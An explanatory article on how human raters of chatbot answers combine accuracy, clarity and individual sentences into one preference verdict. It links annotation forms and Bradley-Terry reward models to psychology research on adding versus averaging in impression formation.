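# How human raters combine the parts of a response into one preference judgment

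## What is a rater asked to do?

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people called raters to judge the models' answers. Developers use these judgments to compare models and train new ones. Most answers are good in some ways and bad in others, but the rater usually has to give a single verdict on the whole answer. How raters reach that verdict affects what language models learn. Psychologists studied how people combine parts into one judgment long before chatbots existed, in experiments on how we form impressions of one another.

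Suppose a user asks why Earth has seasons. Response A has six clear sentences. The first five explain that Earth's axis tilts by about 23 degrees, that the hemisphere tilted toward the Sun gets more direct sunlight and longer days, that it has summer while the other has winter, that the two swap after six months, and that the seasons change little near the equator. The sixth says that Earth is closest to the Sun in July, which is false because it is closest in January. Response B is a single correct sentence, which says that the tilt of Earth's axis points each hemisphere toward the Sun for part of the year.

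A student probably learns more from response A but also comes away with a false belief. Sensible people could disagree about which response is better, but a rater has to give a single judgment.

### Ratings, choices and a real form

Annotation projects mainly use two kinds of task. In a rating task, the rater scores a response on a numerical scale, such as 1 to 5. In a pairwise task, the rater reads two responses to the same prompt (the user's request) and picks the better one, sometimes also marking how much better it is. Many projects use both, although people may judge a response differently when they see it beside another.

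Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, published the full instructions for one such project at the chipmaker Nvidia. More than 6,400 raters took part, and the result was a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. For each pair of responses the form asks the following:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Correctness and completeness | 1 to 5, plus checkboxes such as "contains incorrect information" |
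| Coherence and clarity | 1 to 5, plus checkboxes for repetitions, contradictions and the like |
| Simple or complex language | 1 to 5, from basic to expert |
| Succinct or verbose | 1 to 5, from short to wordy |
| Helpfulness, or overall quality | 1 to 5, with a written reason of 50 to 250 words |
| Which response is better? | Slightly better, better or much better, in either direction, or "neither response is valid"; a reason of one or two sentences |

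A rater would tick the box for incorrect information in Response A. On a strict reading, the response could then get at most a 3 for correctness, even with five true sentences, because the description of a 4 rules out misleading information while that of a 3 allows a mix of right and wrong. The rater would give it a 5 for clarity. There is no formula for the overall score. Wang and colleagues define it as a rating that takes in all the other scores and any further quality the form has not covered, so the rater has to decide how to combine them.

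Raters should then choose between the responses based on the overall scores, picking "much better", for instance, when the gap is two points or more. Correctness comes next in priority, followed by clarity, while length and complexity mostly break ties. Raters should also weigh errors by their impact, not just count them. The guidelines give the example of a question about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but names England. The first should rank higher even though it has two errors and the other has only one.

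Other projects arrange the same elements differently. Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab*, had raters compare two responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and told them to answer each of the five questions independently. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a form on which raters first score each response for factual grounding, safety and format, then compare the responses as wholes.

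Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, asked 16 experts to choose between long research reports. They asked for "a holistic judgement rather than a strict weighted sum" of four criteria, and set no fixed weights because they wanted the choices to show how people trade the criteria off. But they also gave the experts an order of priority for cases where the criteria conflict. Those are the cases that involve trade-offs, so the choices reflect partly that order and partly the experts' own priorities.

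The same problem appears in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Its raters scored each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about particular faults, and then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The instructions told them to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Even then, they could prefer a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful and the stakes were low. Response A arguably fits that exception, though the rater must again decide whether one false sentence in six makes it "only slightly" less truthful. The same conscientious rater, with the same tastes, could therefore prefer A under one set of instructions and B under another.

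### Attributes and segments

A part of a response is anything in it that a person can judge separately, either an attribute or a segment. An attribute is a quality of the whole response, such as accuracy, tone or completeness. A segment is a stretch of the response, such as a sentence, a claim or a step in a calculation. On the Nvidia form, raters judge attributes.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four raters highlighted the stretches they liked or disliked in each of two responses, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better response. On average they marked 4.7 disliked stretches per response and only 0.5 liked ones. These counts are little evidence of what drove their choices, because the project's aim was to find passages to rewrite.

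On the 100 items that all four raters annotated, they agreed moderately well in their choices but hardly at all on the exact stretches they marked. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that raters didn't have to mark everything, so a rater might well have endorsed a mark that someone else made. Still, segments are harder to pin down than attributes. The form's designer fixes the list of attributes in advance, and it doesn't change with the length of the response. Longer responses have more segments, and where each segment begins and ends depends on who marks it.

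The same combination rule, the function that turns the values of the parts into the overall judgment, can produce the opposite preference when the parts are attributes instead of segments. Suppose a rater averages scores on a scale of 1 to 5. Response A has five true sentences, which get 5 each, and a false one, which gets 1. Response B has one sentence, which gets 5. Averaging these segment scores favors B, 5 to about 4.3. If the rater instead gives A 3 for accuracy, 5 for clarity and 5 for completeness, and gives B 5, 5 and 2, averaging favors A, about 4.3 to 4.

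| | Average over segments | Average over attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | (5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 1) / 6 = 4.33 | (3 + 5 + 5) / 3 = 4.33 |
| Response B | 5.00 | (5 + 5 + 2) / 3 = 4.00 |

B scores higher when raters score segments, but A scores higher when they score attributes. The numbers are invented, but the reason for the reversal is general. B's weakness is what it leaves out, and raters can't score a sentence that isn't there. Saying that raters "average" is therefore not very informative without specifying what they average over.

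### From verdicts to a reward model

Training a language model takes far more judgments than people could give by hand, so developers use a reward model in place of the raters. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, and developers train it so that its numbers predict human judgments.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe for the method, usually called RLHF. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use the reward model to score the language model's responses and adjust the language model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. As of the November 2026 edition, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes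 training on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF remains the main tool for qualities that are hard to specify.

To fit the reward model, developers need a formula that links its scores to the raters' choices. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the Bradley-Terry model as the most common basis:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and the function σ turns the gap between them into the predicted probability that a rater chooses A. If r(A) is 1.2 and r(B) is 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the probability is σ(0.8), or about 69%. Equal scores give 50%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap.

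Training fits the model's scores to the raters' choices. For each choice, the training procedure computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen response. With the scores above, the loss is 0.37 if a rater picks A and 1.17 if a rater picks B. The procedure adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. If 69 out of 100 raters choose A and no other data affect the scores, the gap between the two scores ends up at about 0.8.

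The formula uses probabilities because people don't always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged 75 pairs a second time and favoured the same response in 51 of them, or 68%. This rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

Ratings can serve as training data too. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared reward models trained on ratings with others trained on pairwise choices, and the best of each kind scored within 0.3 percentage points of each other on RewardBench, a test of reward models. Some developers replace the single human verdict with a reward built from a rubric, a list of criteria that they check one by one.

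The choice of reward model has large effects. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B separately against reward models fitted to different parts of their data. Its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the reward model fitted to the English-language data, and to 69.8 with the one fitted to the multilingual data. Each run also used its own training prompts, so the reward model may not account for the whole difference.

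### What the record keeps

In the Bradley-Terry formula, r is the score for a whole response, with no separate terms for accuracy or for the sentence about July. The reward model has to learn from the raters' verdicts whether and how those things affect the score.

A preference dataset records little about each judgment beyond the verdict. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human judgments, each made up of a question, two answers and a label for the preferred one. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe much the same contents for preference datasets generally, often with a timestamp and less reliably with an identifier for the rater. The label may also combine several people's verdicts. At Nvidia, three to five raters judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three scores that agreed most.

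In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) object to the single overall score because it hides how annotators reached their decision and what they traded away. Some projects collect more than a score. Lv and colleagues had each expert write down the dominant reason for a choice, but used these notes only for quality control. About half of the short explanations in the Nvidia data contain words related to correctness, and about half contain words related to coherence. These figures show what raters mention when they have to give a reason, but not how they weighed it.

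*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read. In one pair about flavourings for beef patties, the annotator focused on a strange remark about mayonnaise being used as a weapon and chose the response that contained it. We can't tell from the reading record whether the annotator found the remark amusing or chose the response in spite of it.

Now suppose two raters both prefer Response B on the seasons. The first decides that the false sentence in Response A outweighs the five true ones. The second rejects any response that contains a false statement. The dataset records the same entry for both. If Response A gained ten more true and useful sentences, the first rater might well switch to A, but the second would not. A reward model fitted to their identical entries must still score the longer response, and the language model will train on that score.

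## Which rules could a rater be using, and how do their predictions differ?

The two raters who preferred Response B on the seasons used different combination rules to reach the same choice. Psychologists and marketing researchers have written many such rules as formulas, and it is fairly easy to construct cases in which they lead to different choices.

In these three invented responses, each number is the value of one sentence judged alone. A positive number means the sentence helps, a negative number means it does harm, and zero means it makes no difference.

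- X has the values 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2.
- Y has the values 4, 4 and 1.
- Z has the values 2 and 2.

X is long and useful but contains an error. Y has two strong sentences and a weak one, and Z is short and of modest, even quality.

### Adding and averaging

Under the sum rule, the overall value V is the weighted total of the parts:

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the value of the first part, w₁ is its weight, or how much it matters, and n is the number of parts. If every weight is 1, X scores 10, Y scores 9 and Z scores 4, so the rater picks X. The error takes two points off X's total, but its other four sentences make up for that.

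The average rule divides the same total by the sum of the weights:

V = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

With equal weights, X now gets 2, Y gets 3 and Z gets 2, so the rater picks Y. In this version the weights are constant, so a part's weight doesn't depend on its own value or on the parts around it.

Averaging and adding can lead to opposite predictions. Birnbaum (1972), in *Morality Judgments*, asked students how wrong it would be to do two bad things, such as pocketing the tip that another customer left for a waitress and poisoning a neighbor's dog. Other students had already rated each act alone on a nine-point scale where lower numbers are worse, and the theft got 4.85 and the poisoning 1.95. The average is 3.4, so a person who averages would find the two acts together less wrong than the poisoning alone, while a person who adds would find them worse.

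Averaging models usually include an initial impression, which is the judgment a person would make with no information at all. It enters the formula as one more part, with value s₀ and weight w₀:

V = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Noventa, Massidda and Vidotto (2010), in *Initial conditions in the averaging cognitive model*, describe the initial impression as a kind of bias that a person brings to the task. Suppose the rater starts from a neutral impression, with s₀ = 0 and w₀ = 1. X then gets 1.67, Y gets 2.25 and Z gets 1.33. Y still wins, but X moves ahead of Z because its five sentences move the judgment further from zero than Z's two. If w₀ is above 15, X also overtakes Y, so an averaging rater whose initial impression has enough weight makes the same choice as a rater who adds.

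### Weights that depend on the parts

A simple way to give bad parts more weight is to triple negative values before adding. X falls to 6 because its error now subtracts 6 points. Y stays at 9 and Z at 4, so the rater picks Y.

Tripling works differently in an average, because the extra weight on a negative part makes the good sentences count for less. If a negative part has a weight of 3 and every other part a weight of 1, X gets (12 − 6) / 7, or 0.86, and drops to last place. The error both pulls the average down and takes up three sevenths of the total weight.

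Why would weights depend on value? Mellers, Richards and Birnbaum (1992), in *Distributional Theories of Impression Formation*, review several theories. People may give more weight to extreme information, to rare information, or to information that leaves less doubt. "Cruel" tells us fairly precisely how much we would like someone, whereas "intelligent" leaves a wide range open. In the model that Mellers and colleagues build on, a person weighs the risk of rating too high, given the bad trait, against the risk of rating too low, given the good one. If the possible values spread evenly around their means, the result is an average in which each weight is one divided by the standard deviation, d:

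V = (s₁/d₁ + s₂/d₂) / (1/d₁ + 1/d₂)

A bad trait with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, combined with a good trait with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, gives an overall value of 3, compared with a plain average of 5. A rater might likewise learn more about an answer's reliability from a false sentence than from a true one.

With configural weighting, a part's weight depends on the other parts it appears with. The same sentence can be the worst in one response and the best in another, and have a different weight in each. The range model is the simplest example. For two parts, Birnbaum (1974), in *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, writes it as the average plus a term for the gap between them:

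V = ½(s₁ + s₂) + ω|s₁ − s₂|

If ω is negative, unevenness lowers the judgment. When s₁ is the higher value, the formula is the same as:

V = (½ + ω)s₁ + (½ − ω)s₂

If ω is −¼, the better part has a weight of ¼ and the worse part ¾. If ω is 0, the formula gives the plain average, and if ω is −½, only the worse part counts, which is the minimum rule. A rater's ω could be anywhere between 0 and −½.

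For longer profiles, *On detecting nonlinear noncompensatory judgment strategies* (Ganzach and Czaczkes, 1995) examines a "scatter" model, which adds a term for the spread of the attribute values to a linear combination. If a rater takes the average and subtracts one standard deviation, X gets 0, Y gets 1.59 and Z gets 2, so the rater prefers Z, the even response.

### Products, minimums and cut-offs

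A rater could also multiply the values, so that V = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ, or take the geometric mean, which is the nth root of that product. Both rules need values that aren't negative, because two errors with negative values would multiply to a positive number. Adding 3 to every value in the example solves this and gives products of 1,296 for X, 196 for Y and 25 for Z.

X wins, but only because of the units. If we divide the shifted values by 10, so that each part has a score between 0 and 1, the products become 0.013, 0.196 and 0.25, and Z wins. Multiplying by a number raises a product if the number is above 1 and lowers it if the number is below 1, so the rule favors longer responses on the first scale and shorter ones on the second. The geometric mean avoids this problem. It favors Y on both scales, with 4.2 for X, 5.8 for Y and 5.0 for Z on the first. But a single part at zero still brings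 the whole judgment to zero.

The minimum rule is V = min(s₁, …, sₙ). X gets −2, Y gets 1 and Z gets 2, so the rater picks Z.

A rater using a cut-off rule, also called a conjunctive rule, accepts a response only if every part reaches a set level. Hauser, Ding and Gaskin (2009), in *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions*, give the example of a car buyer with minimum levels for features such as fuel economy, crash-test ratings and leg room. With a cut-off at zero, X fails while Y and Z pass, so the rater needs a second rule to choose between Y and Z. Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, model a buyer who rules out every option that fails the screen and compares the rest by their overall value. A rater who screens and then adds would pick Y, although Y contains the weaker sentence,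 because a part that passes the cut-off affects the choice only through the total.

Under a lexicographic rule, the rater ranks the attributes by importance and compares the responses on the first. The second attribute matters only if the responses tie on the first, the third only if they tie again, and so on. The rule requires attributes that all the responses share, so it fits the attribute scores in the seasons example but not the sentences of X, Y and Z. A rater who puts accuracy first picks B without comparing the other attributes, even though A has the higher average.

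A weighted sum can produce the same choices as a lexicographic rule. Hauser and colleagues point out that weights such as 4, 2 and 1 are enough for yes-or-no attributes, because the two lower attributes together are worth only 3. For whole-number scores from 1 to 5, the weights 25, 5 and 1 work, because one point of accuracy is worth 25 and the largest possible gains in clarity and completeness add up to 24. Kohli (2007) derives the general conditions under which a linear formula can represent a lexicographic rule in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*.

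The table collects the results for X, Y and Z.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 9 | 4 | X |
| Sum, negative values tripled | 6 | 9 | 4 | Y |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 2 | Y |
| Average with a neutral initial impression (weight 1) | 1.67 | 2.25 | 1.33 | Y |
| Average, negative parts with weight 3 | 0.86 | 3 | 2 | Y |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 0 | 1.59 | 2 | Z |
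| Geometric mean, after adding 3 to each value | 4.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 | Y |
| Minimum | −2 | 1 | 2 | Z |
| Cut-off at zero | fails | passes | passes | Y or Z |

A rater who picks Y could be following any of six rules. Researchers narrow them down by varying the parts of the response in a controlled way and observing how the judgment changes.

### Adding a mildly good part

Start with a response that has two sentences worth 4 each, and add one worth 1. The sum rises from 8 to 9, but the average falls from 4 to 3. In general, adding a part with value s and weight w to a response with overall value V and total weight W changes the average by:

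w(s − V) / (W + w)

An averaging rater likes the response better only if the new part is better than the response was without it, while a rater who adds likes it better whenever the new part has positive value. The same is true of a rater who triples negative values, since the new part isn't negative.

A fall in the judgment is evidence against both sums, but it doesn't prove that the rater averages, because the minimum also falls, from 4 to 1. Adding a sentence worth 4 to a response with sentences worth 4 and 1 would distinguish averaging from taking the minimum, since the average rises from 2.5 to 3 while the minimum stays at 1.

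Adding a part that is only as good as the old ones can raise a judgment even if the rater averages, provided the average includes a lower initial impression. With one, two and three sentences worth 4 each, a plain average stays at 4, but an average that includes a neutral initial impression of 0 with weight 1 rises from 2 to 2.67 to 3. *Averaging processes in ratings*, which had people rate how desirable it would be to shop at various stores, uses a neutral starting expectation to explain this kind of rise.

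The test works on model responses only if the rater considers the added sentence good, and a scale from 1 to 5 has no zero point separating good from bad. A sentence that gets a 2 might be slightly useful or slightly annoying, and if it's annoying, the sum falls too. The sentence also makes the response longer, so a rater who adds up attributes, including brevity, could mark the response down.

The test also requires varying the number of parts. If the number is fixed and the weights are constant, the denominator of the average is the same for every response. With five equally weighted parts, for instance, the average is always one fifth of the sum. An initial impression adds only a constant. Adding and averaging then rank all responses identically, and no set of ratings can distinguish them, which is why Birnbaum calls both "additive". So we can't tell from scores on a form with a fixed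 list of qualities, such as Nvidia's, whether raters add the qualities or average them. The number of sentences does vary, so the two rules can be tested on segments.

### Changing one part at a time

Even with a fixed number of parts, researchers can test whether the effect of one part depends on another. They use a factorial design, in which each part takes several values and people judge every combination. They plot the judgments against the value of the first part, with a separate line for each value of the second. If people add, or average with constant weights, the lines are parallel, because a given improvement in the first part has the same effect whatever the value of the second.

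Suppose two parts can each be worth 1 or 9:

| Rule | Both 1 | One 1, one 9 | Both 9 | Gain from improving one part when the other is 1 | Gain when the other is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 1 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Range model, ω = −¼ | 1 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Product | 1 | 9 | 81 | 8 | 72 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 8 |

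Under the last four rules, the lines diverge because improving one part has little effect on the overall judgment while the other part is poor. Under the multiplicative rule, the lines are straight and fan out.

A sum in which negative values count three times still gives parallel lines, because an error worth −2 lowers the total by six points whether the rest of the response is brilliant or dull. The lines diverge only if a bad part also reduces the influence of the other parts, as in an average that gives bad parts more weight. Two raters could therefore both be harsh on errors while only one produces diverging lines.

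Divergence alone doesn't identify the rule. The range model and the geometric mean give the same numbers in the table, and so does an average in which a part worth 1 has three times the weight of a part worth 9. Intermediate values help a little, since for parts worth 1 and 5 the range model gives 2 and the geometric mean gives 2.24. Value-dependent weights are harder to rule out, because each value can have its own weight and the lines can diverge and then come together again. With two parts at three levels each, Noventa and colleagues count fourteen unknowns in such a model, including the initial impression, but the design yields only nine mean judgments. Having people also judge each part alone adds six more mean judgments.

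The rating scale can also hide an adding rule. The prediction of parallel lines assumes both that people add and that their ratings are a linear measure of what they think (Anderson, 2016, *Information Integration Theory*). For example, a rater who adds might have impressions of 0, 1 and 2 but report them as 1, 3 and 9, tripling the rating at each step. The ratings would then diverge even though the impressions give parallel lines.

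Stretching the rating scale can't explain lines that cross, because it can't change which of two people gets the higher rating. In one of Birnbaum's experiments, people liked an aggressive honest person more than a hesitant honest one, but liked an aggressive rude person less than a hesitant rude one. Similarly, a confident tone might raise the rating of a chatbot's answer if the answer is right and lower it if the answer is wrong.

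For lines that diverge without crossing, Birnbaum's solution was to have people judge differences directly. For example, people judge how much more likable a loyal and understanding person is than a malicious and understanding one, then do the same for a loyal and obnoxious person and a malicious and obnoxious one. Both comparisons replace "malicious" with "loyal" and keep the other trait the same. If people add, the two differences are equal and should get equal ratings, however unevenly people use the scale. If people consistently see the first difference as larger, the divergence reflects how they combine the traits, not how they use the scale. Raters who mark one response as "slightly better" or "much better" make roughly this kind of judgment, so developers could run the same test with suitably matched pairs.

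### Making up for a flaw

The compensation test shows whether enough strength elsewhere can make up for a flaw. Suppose a response has an error worth −2 and a growing number of sentences worth 3. A rater who adds prefers the response to Z once it has three good sentences. A rater who averages is indifferent between the two at four, which is response X, and prefers the longer response at five. However many of these sentences the response has, its average stays below 3, so this rater would prefer it to Y only if it had better sentences.

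Under the minimum rule, or a cut-off at zero, adding more sentences or better ones does not help a response. Under a lexicographic rule, the response that scores lower on the most important attribute loses, regardless of its other scores.

The range model lies in between. With ω at −¼, a one-point drop in the worse part cancels a three-point rise in the better part. With ω at −0.45, it cancels a 19-point rise, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. A rater can therefore appear to allow no compensation because the scale is too short for any strength to be large enough. Extreme weights in a sum have the same effect, so some researchers call a sum compensatory only if its weights stay within a limit. Hauser and colleagues report that the usual limit allows one attribute to matter at most four times as much as another.

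The minimum rule and the cut-off rule make different predictions when the size of the flaw changes. Suppose the error in X shrinks from −2 to −1 and then to 0. Under the minimum rule, each step improves the judgment by one point. With a cut-off at zero, the first step changes nothing, and the second makes the response acceptable.

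## Do people add the parts up or average them?

In 1965 the psychologist Norman Anderson tested what happens when mildly good parts are added to very good ones. He asked people how likable they would find a person described by two or four adjectives. Some adjectives were very favorable or unfavorable, and others only mildly so. The main comparison was between two very favorable adjectives alone and the same number with two mildly favorable ones added.

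People rated a description with two very favorable and two mildly favorable adjectives lower than one with only the two very favorable adjectives. Similarly, two mildly unfavorable adjectives made a very bad description seem less bad. Averaging predicts both results, whereas adding predicts that the milder adjectives would make the judgments more extreme.

Adding could also explain the lower judgments if people took the mildly favorable adjectives as faint praise and counted them against the person, but Anderson later ran a study that deals with this objection. People judged the statesmanship of US presidents from one or two biographical paragraphs. A middling paragraph raised the judgment when it was paired with an unflattering one and lowered it when it was paired with a flattering one. If people were adding, the middling paragraph would have moved both judgments in the same direction.

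Anderson built a general theory of judgment, information integration theory, around such experiments. According to the theory, a person gives each piece of information a value and a weight, combines them into one impression, and turns that impression into a response, such as a number on a scale. Anderson came to regard three combination rules (adding, averaging and multiplying) as general laws of psychology. Averaging has been especially influential, and *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes* counts it among the two best-supported findings in research on human judgment.

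### Why more of the same helps

Anderson's 1965 experiment also produced a result that looks like adding. People liked a person described by four very favorable adjectives better than a person described by two. Psychologists call this the set-size effect. Levin, Schmidt and Norman, in *Person preference choices*, found it in choices too. Their participants read descriptions of two people and chose which one they would rather have as a friend. They tended to pick the person with more adjectives when the adjectives were positive, and the person with fewer when the adjectives were negative.

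A plain average can't explain this, but an average that includes a neutral initial impression can. If that impression has a value of 0 and the same weight as each part, then the judgment of n parts worth s each is:

V = ns / (n + 1)

The judgment gets closer to s as n grows. The table uses the same weights for Anderson's three kinds of description, with invented values of +3 for a very favorable adjective and +1 for a mildly favorable one.

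| Parts | Sum | Plain average | Average with a neutral initial impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of +3 | 6 | 3 | 6 / 3 = 2.0 |
| Four of +3 | 12 | 3 | 12 / 5 = 2.4 |
| Two of +3 and two of +1 | 8 | 2 | 8 / 5 = 1.6 |

Only the last column matches both of Anderson's results. With two parts of +3, a third of the weight is on the neutral starting point, so the judgment is only 2.0. Adding two more parts of +3 raises it, while adding two parts of +1 lowers it. Adding one part of +2.5 to the original two would also raise it, to about 2.1, even though that part is weaker than either of them.

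The initial impression is a convenient addition because nobody observes it directly and researchers can choose its weight to fit the data. But it still restricts the results the model can produce. One, two, three and four parts of +3 give judgments of 1.5, 2.0, 2.25 and 2.4, so each new part adds less than the one before, and the judgment never reaches 3.

In *Averaging processes in ratings and choices based on numerical information*, Levin (1974) found both of Anderson's effects with grocery prices. Participants saw sets of prices, supposedly from different stores, then rated the stores and chose between pairs of them. In the first experiment, adding neutral prices made good stores less attractive and bad stores more attractive. Under the sum rule, neutral prices should change nothing because each is worth zero. In the second experiment, a larger number of favorable or unfavorable prices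 produced more extreme ratings.

Averaging makes sense for prices, though, because a shopper wants to know how expensive a store is, and each price is evidence of that. A larger sample is better evidence, so it should also move a cautious shopper's judgment further from neutral. Adjectives may work similarly if people treat them as evidence about what someone is like. A useful sentence in an answer is different because it also benefits the reader directly.

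The set-size effect appears reliably when the same people judge descriptions of different lengths, but it has often disappeared when each person sees only one length. Levin and Kaplan argue in *The set-size effect in personality impression formation is not an artifact* (1974) that the effect is still real, because it also appears in paired comparisons and in some experiments where each person sees only one length.

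### Packages and lists of reasons

In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) asked whether people who put a package together expect others to average its parts. In the first four studies, "presenters" chose between a package and the same package with a small extra. "Evaluators" saw only one of the two and judged it.

| Package and extra | Evaluators' judgment without the extra | With the extra | Presenters who included the extra |
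|---|---|---|---|
| iPod Touch and cover, plus one free song | $242 | $177 | 11 of 12 |
| Hotel with a five-star pool, plus a three-star restaurant | $109 a night | $92 a night | 54 of 75 |
| $750 fine for littering, plus two hours of community service | Severity 5.83 out of 7 | 5.22 | 25 of 29 |
| $1,750 scholarship, plus $15 for textbooks | Generosity 4.29 out of 7 | 3.34 | 32 of 50 |

The scholarship is the most striking case because the extra is money, so people could easily have added the two amounts. They might well have done so if they had seen both offers together. *The presenter's paradox revisited* (Krüger, Mata and Ihmels, 2014) attributes the paradox to how people evaluate the options.

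In another study, Weaver and colleagues told some evaluators to form a general impression of the scholarship and others to memorize its components for a later test. Those who formed an impression were less happy with the scholarship when it included the textbook money (4.85) than when it didn't (6.00). Among those who memorized the components, the scores were 6.69 with the money and 6.44 without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The drop therefore seems to depend on people looking at the package as a whole.

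These studies have weaknesses. Only 42 people priced the iPod packages. In a study about a film director's portfolio, the preprint reports an average rating of 7.06 on a scale that ends at 7. The marketing agency Speero repeated the iPod study with 596 people in *Does the Presenter's Paradox actually work in digital marketing*. The free song lowered the average price by $11, compared with $65 in the original. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from Speero's figures, runs from a $27 drop to a $5 rise, so the $11 drop could easily be chance, but the interval excludes an effect as large as the original one.

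Speero also tested six other products. Most of the results weakly supported the paradox, but people valued a camera about $50 more when it came with a spare battery. Speero suggests this might be because the picture showed the battery. A spare battery is also useful, and averaging predicts a lower valuation only if the extra seems worse than the rest of the package.

Reasons in an argument are closer to the sentences of a chatbot's answer. *"Top 10" reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) compared real public campaigns that listed ten reasons to do something with short versions containing only the strongest reasons. Of 34 smokers who read either two or ten reasons to quit, those who read two rated their inclination to quit at 5.36 out of 7, against 3.90 for those who read ten. Students who read three reasons to vote were also more likely to say they would vote than students who read ten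 (6.25 against 5.54).

The smoking result is larger than averaging predicts. When participants rated the reasons one at a time, the two strong ones averaged 6.61 for seriousness and the eight weaker ones 5.79, so the full list should have scored about 5.95. Smokers gave it 4.80 on a combined measure of seriousness and risk, which is lower than the weak reasons scored on their own. A low initial impression can't explain this, because it would have lowered the two-reason list more than the full list. The separate ratings apparently came from a larger group that included nonsmokers, and the sample of smokers was small. The long list may also have bored or annoyed people.

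Speero ran a version of this study with about 600 people. Three reasons made the consequences of smoking seem slightly more serious than ten did (6.59 against 6.37), but ten reasons made smoking seem riskier than three did (6.46 against 6.06).

Attention also seems to matter. In a study of reasons to exercise, Weaver and colleagues measured how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking. Those who enjoyed it most were more persuaded by three reasons than by ten, while those who enjoyed it least were slightly more persuaded by ten. Weaver and colleagues also cite a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, in which students heard arguments for a new exam. When the exam would not affect them, nine bad arguments persuaded them more than three good ones. Hurried raters might similarly reward an answer for its length.

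### Irrelevant information

Irrelevant information also makes people's judgments less extreme, which psychologists call the dilution effect. In one experiment that Weaver and colleagues cite, participants predicted lower grades for a student who studied 31 hours a week if they were also told that the student played tennis a few times a month.

*Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment by Shanteau (1975) in which people's estimates can be compared with the correct answer. Shanteau drew beads from one of two boxes, putting each bead back after drawing it. In box A 70% of the beads were white and 30% red, and in box B the proportions were reversed. After two white beads, the probability that they came from box A is about 84%, but participants put it at 69.3% on average. The next two beads were one white and one red,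 a pair that is equally likely with either box and so leaves the correct answer unchanged. The average estimate fell to 64.0%, and after another such pair it fell to 60.6%.

Irrelevant information adds nothing to a sum, but it still has weight in an average, so it pulls the judgment toward neutral. The dilution effect therefore supports the average rule. Averaging is a mistake in this case, whereas a shopper who averages prices is making good use of the evidence. The dilution effect also differs from the presenter's paradox, where the extra part has some value. In an answer about grades, a remark about tennis would be irrelevant, while a fact of minor interest would be more like the free song in the presenter's paradox.

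### Where averaging fails

In *Set-size effect in impression formation as a function of set homogeneity-heterogeneity*, Singh had 30 people rate imaginary persons described by four or eight traits that were either homogeneous or heterogeneous. The averaging model predicted a similar set-size effect for both types of description, but Singh found the effect only for the homogeneous ones.

The effect of an extra trait also depends on how similar it is to the others. Thompson (1976), in *An Idiographic Analysis of Trait Integration Processes in Impression Formation*, had 27 students rate people they knew and used the ratings to work out which traits each student treated as similar. The students then judged imaginary persons from two or three traits, all positive or all negative. An extra trait made the judgment more extreme in every condition, but it had much more effect if the traits came from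 different dimensions than if they were near-synonyms. Anderson's equal-weight model does not distinguish these cases, and it fitted the judgments less well than a model that discounts repetition. Models with some kind of summation did no better, because they all predicted more extreme judgments than the students gave.

People can also switch between adding and averaging when the question changes. In *Adding and Averaging Effects in Impression Formation*, participants judged economic status from sets of incomes. They gave higher ratings to sets with the higher total when the incomes belonged to one person or one family, but to sets with the higher average when the same incomes belonged to different members of a group.

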